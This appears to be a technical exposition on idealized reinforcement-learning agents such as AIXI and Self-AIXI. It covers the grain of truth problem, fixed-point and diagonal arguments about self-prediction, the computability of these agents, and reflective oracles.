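One way to avoid the loop is to use a class whose only member is a self-consistent policy. If π is the only member, the self-model is π itself, and π is self-consistent if it always takes the action with the highest value Q^π. Changing a single action then cannot improve π after any history, and with discounted rewards this makes π optimal under ξ. So the only self-consistent one-policy classes are those that contain an optimal policy for ξ, such as AIXI's.

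Such an agent acts as well as AIXI by its own estimate, but its self-model gives weight 1 to the right answer from the start and never learns anything. Writing down the class would also require solving AIXI's planning problem, and Self-AIXI was meant to replace that planning. The equivalent for games starts with any Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own, and each player's class contains only that player's equilibrium strategy. The grain of truth holds, but Wyeth and colleagues, who describe this solution, consider it uninteresting because it does not necessarily model learning.

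Small classes can do a little better. Wyeth and colleagues discuss an example from Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who introduced the grain of truth condition in 1993. Two players play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. For each round t, the class contains a strategy that cooperates until round t and defects from then on. It also contains a strategy that never defects first. Every strategy in the class responds to any defection by defecting forever.

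If a player believes that the opponent is using some strategy in this class, then the player expects the opponent to defect forever once either of them has defected, and the best reply is to do the same. Before that, the player only has to decide when, if ever, to defect first. Every such plan is in the class, so the best reply is too, whatever probabilities the player assigns to the opponent's strategies. The player still has to learn when the opponent will defect. However, the argument relies on this one game, which both players know.

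At the other extreme, the class of all policies automatically contains the agent's policy, but it is uncountable. Even with only two actions and percepts that carry no information, every infinite sequence of lefts and rights is a different deterministic policy. A prior cannot give positive weight to all of these. At most ten policies can have a weight of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on, so only countably many can have positive weight.

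Using a more sophisticated self-model instead of a weighted average would not help. When there are two actions, for any self-model ζ there is a policy that always takes the action to which ζ assigns a lower probability, or left if the probabilities are equal. That policy gives its own first t actions probability 1, while ζ gives them at most 2⁻ᵗ. So no self-model dominates every policy, and ζ's prediction error on this policy grows by at least 0.69 nats at every step. A usable class has to leave out most policies but still include the policy that the agent computes from it.

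### A fixed-point argument for one unknown policy

Trial and error never found the coin-tossing policy in the exploring agent's loop, but that policy was consistent with the class containing it. The argument below, again a derivation, applies a standard theorem to the definitions above to show that such a policy always exists.

Fix the world-model ξ and a countable base class with mixture ζ₀. The base class must include a policy that gives every action positive probability after every history, and a uniformly random policy will do. Choose a weight w between 0 and 1, and reserve it for a policy π that is still unknown. The self-model is then

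ζ_π(a₁…a_t) = w π(a₁…a_t) + (1 − w) ζ₀(a₁…a_t).

Let B(π) be the set of best responses to this self-model, meaning all policies that, after every history, play only actions with the highest value under ξ and ζ_π. They may randomize among tied actions in any way. The goal is to find a π in B(π). Such a π would be a Self-AIXI policy for a class in which it has weight w.

Shizuo Kakutani proved the relevant theorem for finite-dimensional sets in 1941, and Ky Fan extended it to infinite dimensions in 1952. Suppose a rule assigns to each point of a compact convex set a non-empty convex subset of that set. If the rule also has a closed graph, a form of continuity for set-valued rules, then some point belongs to the subset assigned to it.

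The exploring agent shows the idea in one dimension. Consider the graph whose horizontal axis is the probability of L in the added policy and whose vertical axis is the probability of L in the agent's response. The response is 0.9 when the added policy plays L less than half the time and 0.1 when it plays L more than half the time. At exactly one half, L and R tie, so every response from 0.1 to 0.9 is allowed. The graph is therefore an unbroken path and must cross the diagonal, where the response equals the added policy, and it crosses at one half.

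Each condition of the theorem corresponds to an assumption about the agent.

*The policies form a compact convex set.* A policy is a list of probability distributions over actions, one for each history. Actions and percepts come from finite sets, so there are countably many histories. Averaging two policies history by history gives another policy, so the set is convex. It is compact because any sequence of policies has a subsequence whose probabilities converge at every history. Because the list is infinite, the proof requires Fan's version of the fixed-point theorem rather than Kakutani's original, which covers only finite-dimensional sets.

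*The action values vary continuously with π.* The self-model's forecast of the next action is a ratio of two probabilities that ζ_π gives to sequences of actions. The base policy that tries everything keeps the denominator above zero. Without it, the forecast could jump. Suppose the only base policy never plays L, and the unknown policy plays L with probability p and then plays g. For every positive p, observing L identifies the unknown policy, so the forecast of g is 1. At p = 0, Bayes' rule gives 0/0. Meulemans and colleagues need a similar condition, which they call "a grain of uncertainty", for their agents, and note that including a uniformly random policy in the class is enough.

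Because of discounting, rewards more than m steps away contribute at most γᵐ to a value. For γ = 0.9 and m = 100, this is less than 0.00003. The nearer rewards depend on finitely many forecasts, each of which changes continuously, so the whole value also changes continuously.

*The best responses form a non-empty, closed and convex set.* There are finitely many actions, so at least one has the highest value. If two policies play only best actions, so does their average at each history. If a sequence of policies and a sequence of best responses to them both converge, the limit of the responses is a best response to the limit of the policies, because any action that the limiting response plays with positive probability was among the best from some point on, and by continuity it is among the best in the limit.

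Random tie-breaking is allowed because it ensures convexity. If the exploring agent had to favour a single action at a tie, its response would jump from 0.9 to 0.1 without crossing the diagonal. Ordinary Self-AIXI doesn't need random tie-breaking, because adding a deterministic π_S already gives a solution.

The argument also covers exploring agents. If the agent chooses uniformly with probability τ and otherwise follows a best response, the set of responses is still non-empty, closed and convex. So for any world-model, base class and exploration rate, some policy meets the membership condition in Kim and Lee's proof. This result matters more than the same result for Self-AIXI because Kim and Lee's proof does not need the off-policy condition.

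### What the argument leaves open

The theorem shows that a policy exists but gives no procedure for finding it, and the replacement loop shows that the obvious procedure can fail. The theorem also doesn't establish how hard the policy is to compute, or whether it could belong to a class defined by some level of computational difficulty.

Maximizing reward would not lead an agent to the right policy either. At the fair coin in the exploring example, L and R are worth the same, so the agent would expect to do equally well by always choosing L or always choosing R. Only the need for consistency fixes the probability at one half, and something other than the agent's preferences has to supply that probability. There may also be several solutions, as in the L/R example, and the theorem does not identify a good one.

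The resulting class is also tailored to one world-model, discount factor and set of prior weights. Changing any of these can change the agent's best responses, and then the added policy may no longer be the agent's own. One could apply the theorem to a countable list of world-models and priors at once, with one unknown policy for each. The resulting single class would work for everything on the list, but only for that list, and there would still be no program for any of the policies.

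Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note that only small classes were known to contain the optimal policies defined over them. They seek a class that contains every computable policy and an optimal policy for every lower semicomputable prior over the class, which is much more than adding one policy. Their solution also uses a fixed point, but for an oracle shared by all the programs, so each policy in the class has a program that computes it using the oracle.

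## Does incomputability keep the policy out of the class?

A diagonal argument shows that no computable mixture dominates every computable policy, so the self-model for a class that contains every computable policy is incomputable. That alone does not put Self-AIXI's policy π_S outside the class, because a policy can be computable even if the mixture it is derived from is not. However, an extension of Leike and Hutter's proof about AIXI shows that π_S is outside the class when the classes of policies and environments are the standard universal ones.

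### A policy that defeats a computable forecaster

The previous section used a policy that always takes the action the self-model considers less likely. If the self-model is estimable, a program can carry out almost the same policy. After each history, it does the following:

1. Compute the self-model's forecast of left to within 0.1.
2. If the result is 0.5 or more, play right. Otherwise, play left.

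The program needs the tolerance because no general method can determine whether an estimable number is exactly 0.5. The self-model assigns a probability of at most 0.6 to each action this policy takes. After 20 steps, the probability it assigns to the whole run is at most 0.6²⁰, or about 0.00004, and this bound falls towards zero as the run continues. So no estimable self-model dominates every computable policy.

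The argument also works against a list of policies. Suppose a program lists deterministic computable policies π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, in the sense that it returns the action of πₙ for any n and any history. A new policy runs πₙ on the current history when it makes its nth move, and takes the other action. Here are the first four moves for one such list, in a world where the percepts carry no information:

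| Policy | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₁: always left | **left** | left | left | left |
| π₂: always right | right | **right** | right | right |
| π₃: alternate, starting with left | left | right | **left** | right |
| π₄: right twice, left twice, repeat | right | right | left | **left** |
| New policy | right | left | right | right |

The new policy is deterministic and computable, but it differs from each πₙ at move n, so it is not on the list. Therefore no program can list all the deterministic computable policies and nothing else.

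A designer who wants an estimable self-model must therefore leave some computable policies out of the class. Catt and colleagues describe a similar choice for environments, between the largest class whose mixture is tractable and a class large enough to contain every possible world. Their experiments used context tree weighting, a tractable predictor. Their approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equalled it in two. A tractable class can evidently be useful, but the diagonal argument applies to it.

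The rewards can make the agent follow a policy that its class lacks. Suppose a known environment runs the agent's self-model and gives a reward of 1 for the action that the two-step procedure selects and 0 for the other. If γ is below 1/2, the immediate reward outweighs any possible later reward, so Self-AIXI always takes the selected action. Its self-model then never assigns the action it takes a probability above 0.6, so the class cannot contain its policy.

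Adding π_S to the class, as in the previous section, fixes this case because the environment still runs the old self-model. But another computable environment can run the new self-model, which leaves π_S outside the enlarged class. So for every class with an estimable mixture, there is a computable environment in which the agent's policy is outside the class.

### Putnam's universal learning machine

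Hilary Putnam published a diagonal argument of this kind in 1963, as an objection to Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Carnap wanted to define how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2018) explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam took the aim of Carnap's programme to be a "universal learning machine" and tried to show that no such machine is possible.

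Putnam set two conditions, and no forecaster meets both. First, if the data follow a computable pattern, the forecast that the pattern will continue should eventually rise above 0.5 and stay there. Second, for any computable pattern, it should be possible to compute how many further confirming observations would be enough to push the forecast above 0.5.

The second condition requires less than a computable forecast, so Putnam's construction has to wait until the forecast of left has demonstrably passed 0.5. The policy plays left until then, plays right once, and repeats the cycle. The resulting sequence is computable, but each right comes when the forecast of left is above 0.5. This version also defeats forecasters for which a program can produce only rising lower bounds on the probabilities.

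Putnam thought that a different method could succeed where Carnap's failed, by accepting the first of scientists' proposed hypotheses that agrees with the data. Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, replies that this method depends on an outside supply of hypotheses, and that any supply containing all the computable ones is incomputable. A Bayesian given the same supply would do equally well, because every computable hypothesis is included in some computable mixture.

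For policies, this means that some computable self-model can learn any given computable policy, although none can learn them all.

### Programs that may never halt

Although no program can list exactly the computable policies, a program can easily list all programs, including those that sometimes run forever. The diagonal construction fails on this larger list because, at move n, the new policy has to wait for program n's answer, which may never come.

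Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin built universal prediction on such a list. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) presents their move from computable measures to lower semicomputable semimeasures as a way to escape diagonalization. A program can list these semimeasures and add up their weighted lower bounds, so their mixture is also lower semicomputable. The class therefore contains, unlike the class of computable measures, a member that dominates every other member.

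But the escape applies only to the probabilities of whole strings. An agent needs forecasts of its next action, which are ratios of two such probabilities and so limit-computable. Putnam's waiting construction shows that these forecasts are not lower semicomputable. If they were, the construction would produce a computable sequence, which the mixture would have to learn even though the sequence is built to defeat its forecasts.

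A policy must also be a proper measure. Rescaling the forecasts so that they add up to 1 keeps them limit-computable, but Leike and Hutter report that the rescaled version of Solomonoff's prior is not lower semicomputable, so it is no longer in the class. Removing the contribution of programs that stop early gives a result that is not even limit-computable.

An agent that uses a computable approximation of the universal self-model has to stop improving each forecast at some point in order to act. As Sterkenburg argues, if a computable rule decides when to stop, the agent's actual forecasts are computable and no longer universal. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) raises the same difficulty, since any computable approximation is itself a computable prior, to which Putnam's argument applies.

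### How hard are AIXI and Self-AIXI to compute?

The *arithmetical hierarchy* sorts problems by the help a program needs to solve them. At level 1, the program needs no help. At level 2, it can use an oracle that decides whether any ordinary program halts, and the problems it can solve are the same ones that limit computation can solve. At level 3, it can use an oracle that decides whether any level-2 program halts, and so on.

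Leike and Hutter proved upper bounds for AIXI with discounted rewards. An agent is near-optimal if its value is always within some fixed ε of the best possible.

| World-model and value | Exactly optimal | Near-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Universal; only futures that never end count | level 4 | level 3 |
| Universal; all rewards count | level 3 | level 2 |
| Known computable environment that never ends | level 2 | level 1 |

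Exact optimality is one level higher than near-optimality because two actions may have equal values, and approximations of those values can move ever closer together without revealing whether they are equal. A near-optimal agent needs only good approximations. Counting rewards from worlds that may end lowers the level again, since the total of those rewards can be approximated from below. The formulas given earlier for AIXI and Self-AIXI count all rewards, so the second row applies to universal world-models.

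Leike and Hutter did not study Self-AIXI, but checking their proofs against its definition shows that the second row applies to it too. Suppose that the self-model and the world-model are both universal mixtures of lower semicomputable semimeasures. Then Q^ζ_ξ is the sum of discounted rewards, weighted by the probabilities of whole histories, divided by the probability of the history so far. Programs can approximate both quantities from below, so the action values are at level 2. Picking an action with nearly the highest value also takes level 2, and picking one with exactly the highest value takes level 3 at most.

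The third row does not apply to Self-AIXI. Once AIXI knows a computable environment, it has nothing incomputable left to work out, apart from exact ties. Self-AIXI still has to predict its own actions, and a version of the L/R choice shows that this can make its policy incomputable even in a trivial world.

Suppose the agent knows that it will face the same choice repeatedly. R gives an immediate reward of 0.45. L gives no immediate reward, but the next step gives a reward of 1 if g follows and 0 if b follows. Sixty steps without reward separate the rounds, and γ = 0.9, so later rounds hardly affect the choice. The agent therefore prefers L if the probability it assigns to g after L is above a threshold that lies within 0.01 of 0.5.

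Suppose π_S were computable. Then we could also compute a policy that always plays L, and then plays b if π_S would have chosen L in that round and g if π_S would have chosen R. If π_S chooses L, the forecast of g is at least 0.49, and if it chooses R, the forecast is at most 0.51. So the self-model gives this policy's second move a probability of at most 0.51 in every round. But the policy class contains every computable policy, so the mixture has to dominate this one, which contradicts that bound.

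Because of the margin, even a Self-AIXI that accepts slightly less than the best action value is incomputable in this world, although a near-optimal AIXI is computable. So with a universal policy class, the forecast can be harder to compute than the search it replaces.

The contradiction involves what π_S does after histories that the agent might never produce. The agent's actual moves in this environment may be simple, and the self-model may predict them well.

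### Is the agent's policy provably outside the universal class?

An incomputable self-model can still produce a computable policy. Suppose the agent knows that left always gives reward 1 and right always gives reward 0, and γ is below 1/2. The immediate reward again outweighs any effect on later forecasts, so Self-AIXI plays left after every history. "Always left" is computable, so any class that contains all the computable policies contains π_S. The incomputability of ζ alone therefore does not show that π_S is outside the class.

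The outcome is different if the agent also has a universal world-model. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI is then never computable, whichever universal computer defines the prior. If it were computable, a program could run an environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent follows AIXI's policy, and reward 1 forever from the first deviation. This environment would be computable, so it would have some positive prior weight w. In this environment, AIXI would learn to expect no reward from following its own policy. But the environment always predicts the percepts correctly, so its weight would never fall below w, and AIXI would value a deviation at w or more. AIXI would therefore eventually deviate from its own policy, which is impossible.

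The proof needs one more step for Self-AIXI, because the agent might expect reward from its usual action if its self-model predicts that it will deviate later. The extension below is derived from the definitions and is not a published theorem.

Suppose Self-AIXI never receives any reward and all its observations are identical, and suppose the sequence of moves it then makes is computable. The environment class then contains an environment, with some weight w, that gives reward 0 while the agent makes these moves and reward 1 forever after any other move. The policy class contains a policy that makes exactly these moves, so the self-model's probability that they will continue for any fixed number of steps approaches 1. The value of the usual action therefore goes to zero, while a deviation remains worth at least w. Self-AIXI would eventually deviate from the sequence, which is a contradiction,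 so the sequence is not computable.

So the unrewarded agent's moves are incomputable, and no computable policy matches π_S. No lower semicomputable policy matches it either. If such a policy always makes a definite move, a program can find the move by waiting until the lower bound on one action's probability passes 1/2, so the policy is computable.

For these universal classes, the assumption π_S ∈ P is false. Catt and colleagues' convergence theorem, as stated, therefore does not apply to the classes they have in mind in their introduction. The agent may still learn to predict itself in a particular environment. The proof concerns an agent that never receives reward, and an agent that does receive reward may settle into a simple routine that some member of the class shares.

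### Can the self-model represent its own improvement?

Catt and colleagues remark, without proof, that if the class contains all computable functions, the mixture policy has enough power "to represent, within itself, the policy evaluation and improvement operation". If that were true of the operation Self-AIXI performs, π_S would belong to the class.

The remark is correct for individual members of the class, up to ties. For any computable policy and any computable environment that never ends, a program can estimate the value of each current action, assuming that the policy chooses all later ones, and pick an action that is nearly the best. The improved policy is also computable, so the class contains it. One can repeat this improvement any finite number of times.

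Self-AIXI, however, improves on the mixture, which requires the mixture's forecasts, and no program can compute those to a stated precision. With a universal world-model, the exact improvement lies outside the class, by the argument about the unrewarded agent. In the repeated L/R choice, even an approximate improvement lies outside the class, although the environment is known and simple. The class contains improvements of its computable members but not, in general, of their average, and only the average matters for π_S.

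### Why a stronger oracle only moves the problem

If every program can consult an oracle that correctly determines whether any ordinary program halts, then programs can compute the forecasts of the old universal mixture. One of these programs implements the near-best version of Self-AIXI built on those forecasts, so the enlarged class contains that agent.

But that agent still uses the old class as its self-model. An agent that uses the enlarged class needs a new mixture, which averages over all the policies that the oracle makes possible. The diagonal argument still applies to this mixture, because it requires only that a program that has a forecast can act against it, whatever else the programs can do.

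Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, describes the same pattern for predictors with any deterministic oracle A. The forecasts of the best predictor over the semimeasures that are lower semicomputable relative to A are limit-computable with A, but not computable with it. A stronger oracle, which decides whether programs with access to A halt, makes those forecasts computable. But it also enlarges the class, and the forecasts of the best predictor over the larger class are not computable with the stronger oracle. Sterkenburg reaches the same conclusion for every level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

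Combining all the levels doesn't help either. The policies at all finite levels together still form a countable class, so a mixture over them exists. If this mixture belonged to some finite level, a policy at that level could act against its forecasts, and the mixture would not dominate that policy. So the mixture must lie above every level it covers.

The proof about Self-AIXI extends to higher levels in the same way. If the policy and environment classes contain everything computable with A, then the unrewarded agent's moves are not computable with A. At every level, the contradiction requires an oracle that gives definite answers, so that a program can reliably do the opposite of what the oracle answers. The reflective oracles that Kusum studies may answer at random in exactly the borderline cases where a definite answer would produce the contradiction.

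## How do reflective oracles avoid the diagonal argument?

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines an oracle that answers questions about programs with access to that same oracle. In borderline cases, it may answer at random. The paper starts with two programs that play matching pennies and know each other's source code. If each program simulates the other to predict its move, neither simulation ends. The oracle avoids this loop because it answers questions about the other program without running it.

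### What the oracle answers

A query consists of a program T, a history h and a threshold p, which is a rational number between 0 and 1. The program may toss coins and may query the oracle. Suppose for now that it always halts and outputs either left or right, and write T(left | h) for the probability that it outputs left after h. The query asks, roughly, whether T(left | h) is greater than p. The oracle answers 1 for yes and 0 for no, and it is *reflective* if two rules hold for every such query:

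- If T(left | h) > p, the answer is 1.
- If T(left | h) < p, the answer is 0.

If the two numbers are equal, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any probability. Each call uses fresh randomness, so an oracle's probability of answering 1 on each query describes it completely.

These rules constrain the oracle's answer based on what T does, but what T does may depend on the oracle's answers, including its answer to this same query. The rules are therefore a consistency condition, and it is not obvious that any oracle satisfies it.

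Programs that may run forever need a slightly more general rule. For each program and history there has to be a crossover value q, such that the answer is 1 for thresholds below q and 0 for thresholds above q. The crossover has to satisfy

T(left | h) ≤ q ≤ 1 − T(right | h).

If T always halts, the two ends coincide, q equals T(left | h), and the original rules return.

Wyeth and colleagues extend the definition to any finite number of actions. A query then also names an action a, and each action has its own crossover value q_a, with

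q_a ≥ T(a | h) for every action a, and Σ_a q_a = 1.

With two actions, the crossover for left determines the one for right. With three, the condition on the sum is needed because the crossovers for a program that never halts could otherwise each be 0.5. These add up to 1.5, so they are not a probability distribution. Wyeth and colleagues also give each symbol a type, so that one oracle can handle both actions and percepts. If a program that should produce an action prints a percept instead, this counts as running forever.

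### A program that does the opposite

A standard technique in computability theory lets a program refer to its own source code. A program can therefore query the oracle on whether it will itself play left with probability greater than 0.5, then play right if the answer is 1 and left if the answer is 0. Meulemans and colleagues call this program the "liar" machine.

Let s be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query. The program then plays left with probability 1 − s.

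| Probability s of answering 1 | Probability that the program plays left | Answer that the rules require | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | always 1 | no |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | always 1 | no |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | any | yes |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | always 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | always 0 | no |

If the oracle always answers 0, the program always plays left, so the answer should have been 1. If the oracle always answers 1, the program always plays right, so the answer should have been 0. More generally, any probability s below 0.5 that the oracle answers 1 fails for the same reason as s = 0, and any s above 0.5 fails for the same reason as s = 1. At s = 0.5, the program's probability of playing left equals the threshold, and the rules permit random answers in that case. Every reflective oracle therefore answers this query with 0 or 1 with equal probability.

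Changing the program changes how often the oracle must answer 1, but does not bring back the paradox. Let s be the probability that the oracle answers 1. If the threshold is 0.9, s has to be 0.1, so that the program plays left with probability 0.9. If the program queries twice at threshold 0.5 and plays left only if both answers are 0, it plays left with probability (1 − s)², so s has to be 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29. A program could also query 101 times at threshold 0.5 and act against the majority. Its probability of playing left then falls steeply as s passes 0.5, but still continuously, and equals 0.5 when s = 0.5.

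The exploring agent whose policy replacements cycled forever had the same structure. Choosing by a fair coin flip made it consistent, but its preferences did not determine that coin. A reflective oracle can supply it. When a program uses the oracle to compare the two actions' values, a tie is a borderline query, and the only consistent answer is 1 with probability 0.5.

### A forecaster that includes its own adversary

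A small example shows what happens to the previous section's argument about mixtures. Suppose a forecaster F gives equal weight to two policies. The first, "mostly left", always plays left with probability 0.9. The second, D, queries the oracle on whether the probability F gives to left is above 0.5, and plays right if the answer is 1 and left if it is 0. F is also a program, which tosses a coin to select one of the two policies and runs it.

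If D plays left with probability d, F's first forecast of left is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × d = 0.45 + 0.5d. d can't be above 0.1, because then the forecast would be above 0.5 and D would always play right, making d 0. It can't be below 0.1 either, because then the forecast would be below 0.5 and D would always play left, making d 1. So d is 0.1 and the forecast is exactly 0.5. D is designed to take the less likely action, but on this move both actions are equally likely.

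D can still surprise F on a later move. If D happens to play left first, its weight in F drops to 0.1. F then gives left a probability of at least 0.81 whatever D does next, so D plays right for certain. F gave right a probability of only 0.19, so this surprise raises D's weight to 0.53. Because D started with weight 1/2, F always gives D's sequence of actions at least half the probability that D itself gives it, so D can't keep surprising F indefinitely.

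The earlier argument assumed that a program can always determine which action the forecaster assigns the lower probability. With a reflective oracle, a program can approximate the forecast to any precision, but it cannot reliably compare the forecast with a threshold when the two are equal. An adversary with a real chance of defeating its forecaster pushes the forecast towards that threshold.

### Completing programs that may never halt

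Suppose a program outputs right with probability 1/2 and left with probability 1/4, and otherwise runs forever. The crossover for left must lie between 1/4 and 1/2. If the oracle's crossover is 0.3, the oracle in effect assigns 0.05 of the missing probability to left and 0.2 to right. The resulting probabilities, 0.3 for left and 0.7 for right, are the program's *completion*.

A second program can recover the completed probability by binary search, using nothing but queries about the first:

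| Threshold | Answer | Interval that contains q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 0.28125 | 1 | 0.28125 to 0.3125 |

Each query halves the interval, so ten queries give q to within a thousandth. If a threshold equals q, the answer may be random, but q is an endpoint of both halves, so later queries still narrow the interval toward q. For instance, if q were 0.375, an answer of 0 at the third query would leave the interval from 0.25 to 0.375, and every later answer would be 1.

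The search never runs the original program, so it cannot get stuck in it. To choose a move, the second program draws a random number between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time, and refines the search as it goes. It plays left once the number is certain to be below q, and right once it is certain to be above. The chance that it still hasn't chosen after ten digits is well below 1 per cent, and it halts with probability 1.

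Completion solves the previous section's problem with universal classes, which was that a list of all programs includes some that run forever. The reflective policy class lists all programs that may query a reflective oracle and replaces each with its completion. Every entry is then a proper probability measure, so there is no need to check which programs halt. Programs that always produce an action keep their own probabilities, so the class contains every policy that a program with this oracle can compute. Conversely, each policy in the class can be computed by such a program.

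The diagonal construction, applied to this list, gives a new policy that at its nth move draws an action from the nth completed policy and plays the other one. A program with the oracle can do this, so the new policy is itself on the list, say at number 500. At move 500 it draws an action from itself and plays the opposite. It plays left there exactly when it draws right, so if it plays left with probability q, then q = 1 − q, and q is 1/2. The drawn and played actions always differ, but both are fair coin tosses, so the new policy has the same action probabilities as entry 500. If the program instead tried to run its own source code directly, it would loop forever at move 500, and completion would fill in some probability there.

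Leike and colleagues used a looser definition, which lets the oracle randomize at any threshold in the gap that non-halting creates. In the example above, it could answer by coin toss everywhere between 1/4 and 1/2. The binary search then ends at a random point, and Leike and colleagues use the expected value of that point as the completed probability. Wyeth and colleagues returned to a single crossover because the looser definition does not extend easily beyond two actions.

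Under either definition, completion depends on the program as well as on its output probabilities. For example, two programs that run forever both output each action with probability zero, but the oracle may complete one to "always left" and the other to a fair coin.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

Fallenstein and colleagues give an elementary proof for finite sets of queries. The set must be closed, meaning that its programs only make queries that are also in the set, and each program must make at most B calls. They turn a set of n such queries into a game with n(2B + 1) players, each with two actions, where any Nash equilibrium yields consistent answers.

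For each query, one main player's probability of choosing action 1 represents the oracle's probability of answering 1. This player's payoff is p for action 0 and the probability that T outputs left for action 1. The player therefore prefers action 1 exactly when the oracle should answer 1, and may randomize when the two payoffs are equal. The other players supply independent copies of the main players' choices, one for each call a program might make. A variant of matching pennies keeps each copy's probabilities equal to the original's. The liar program needs three players. Any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria can compute these answers.

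The full oracle must answer infinitely many queries about programs that can refer to one another without limit. The proof that it exists uses the Kakutani–Fan fixed-point theorem, as the derivation for a single unknown policy did, but the unknown is now the oracle.

A candidate assigns each query a probability of answering 1 and each program a guess at its completed output distribution. A program here includes the current contents of its memory, so a half-finished computation is also a program. There are countably many queries and programs, and each is assigned a probability or a finite distribution, so the candidates form a compact convex set.

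A set-valued map then sends each candidate to all the candidates that follow from it by one round of correction:

- *Answers.* If the old guess gives T a probability of left above p, the new answer is 1. If it is below p, the new answer is 0. If it equals p, any probability will do.
- *Guesses.* If T is about to output an action, the new guess gives that action probability 1. If T is about to make an ordinary step, the new guess is the old guess for the state it moves to. If T is about to toss a coin or query the oracle, the new guess is the average of the old guesses for the two possible next states, weighted by the coin's or the oracle's probabilities.

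A fixed point is a candidate that can result from its own correction. For such a candidate, it follows by induction on t that the guess for each action a is at least the probability that T outputs a within t steps. Since this holds for every t, the guess is at least T(a | h). The guesses for all actions add up to 1, as they do for every candidate. They are therefore valid crossover values, and the answers match them, so the oracle is reflective.

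Each correction depends only on the next step, so programs that run forever cause no problem. For such a program, the conditions require only that the guess at each step equal the guess at the next, so any constant guess satisfies them.

The map meets the theorem's conditions. Some correction always exists, and the average of two permitted corrections is also permitted. The graph is closed because if a sequence of guesses converges to a value above p, the guesses are eventually all above p, so the corresponding answers are eventually all 1 and their limit is 1. By the same argument, the limit is 0 if the guesses converge to a value below p. If they converge to p itself, any limit is permitted.

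The liar program shows why the proof needs random answers. Its required answer jumps from 1 to 0 at s = 0.5. Allowing every answer from 0 to 1 at that point fills the gap, as random tie-breaking did for the exploring agent.

### Computing a reflective oracle in the limit

The fixed-point proof does not provide a way to find a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues gave an algorithm that converges to one. It works through a list of all queries and builds partial oracles. A partial oracle of level k answers only the first k queries, with probabilities that are multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, so each level has finitely many partial oracles.

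The algorithm tests a level-k candidate by running each program in the first k queries for k steps. If a program makes a call that the candidate does not cover, the run stops without output. For covered calls, the algorithm rounds the probability of each answer down slightly. The runs therefore give lower bounds on the probability of each output. The candidate fails if a lower bound contradicts one of its answers, for instance if the lower bound on a program playing left is above p but the candidate does not answer 1. For more than two actions, Wyeth and colleagues add a check that the crossovers can still add up to 1.

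When a candidate passes, the algorithm moves on to level k + 1 and looks for a passing candidate that changes none of the earlier answers by more than 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾. If there is none, it backtracks. For example, suppose the algorithm has answered the liar program's query with a definite 0. Once it runs the liar for enough steps to find that the liar plays left, the candidate fails, and the algorithm has to revise earlier choices.

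Rounding the answers of a true reflective oracle gives a path through the levels that never fails. Each level has finitely many candidates, so the algorithm backtracks to it only finitely often, and its choice there eventually becomes permanent. After level k, the remaining changes to any answer add up to at most 2⁻ᵏ, so all the answers converge. Leike and colleagues show that the limit is reflective. Their algorithm is explicit, but the proof that it never runs out of candidates depends on the fixed-point theorem.

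The oracle is therefore limit-computable, and Wyeth and colleagues say that their results can be approximated arbitrarily closely. But the error at any time is unknown. An answer that has survived a trillion tests may still change, because some program in a query may output something only after the trillionth step. At any finite stage, the answers are consistent only with the runs so far, so an agent that acts on them does not have a reflective oracle. The search is also infeasible, since with two actions there are about 10³⁰ candidates at level ten, for just ten queries.

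No better algorithm could remove the uncertainty altogether, because no reflective oracle is computable. If a program could compute, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle answers 1 to any query, a variant of the liar could use it to compute the oracle's answer to the question about the variant, and do the opposite. This variant never randomizes, so its probability of left is 0 or 1, and the oracle has to give a definite answer. A precision of 1/3 is enough to tell a definite 0 from a definite 1, so the variant would contradict the oracle, which is impossible. The ordinary liar can't do this because a query returns only one random answer, not the probability of each answer.

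The blog post *resource limited reflective oracles* describes an explicitly computable variant that gives accurate answers only about sufficiently short-running programs.

Reflective oracles can nevertheless be weaker than halting oracles. If a program runs forever, the oracle's answer about its output does not show that it never halts. Leike and colleagues prove that no single program can solve the halting problem when given any reflective oracle. If one could, it would work with their limit-computable oracle too. A program could then use that solution to compute the oracle's answers and contradict them as above.

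The post *the consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting* studies a related task without randomness, which is to guess whether a program returns true or false. The guess only has to be right if the program halts. The post proves that this is strictly easier than the halting problem. A comment on it adds that some reflective oracles are "low", meaning that the halting problem for programs with access to such an oracle is no harder than the ordinary halting problem.

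### Many oracles, and a different class for each

More than one oracle can satisfy the definition. For example, a program could make the same query about itself as the liar does, but play left if the answer is 1 and right if it is 0. If the oracle answers 1 with probability s, the program plays left with probability s, which is consistent for s = 0, s = 0.5 and s = 1. Some reflective oracles therefore make the program always play left and others make it always play right, and nothing in the program favours either outcome.

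The choice of reflective oracle can affect how much reward agents get. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that when agents use the oracle to compare the payoffs of their actions, for every Nash equilibrium of a finite game with rational payoffs, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. Suppose two agents each receive 1 if both play left, 0.5 if both play right, and 0 if they differ. With the same programs, both agents play left and receive 1 under one reflective oracle, both play right and receive 0.5 under another, and each plays left with probability 1/3 and receives 1/3 on average under a third.

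Wyeth (2025) suggested in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that agents playing against copies of themselves would probably need a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle, but had not studied how to choose one. The search algorithm does not help with this choice, because the oracle it converges to depends on arbitrary details such as the order of the queries.

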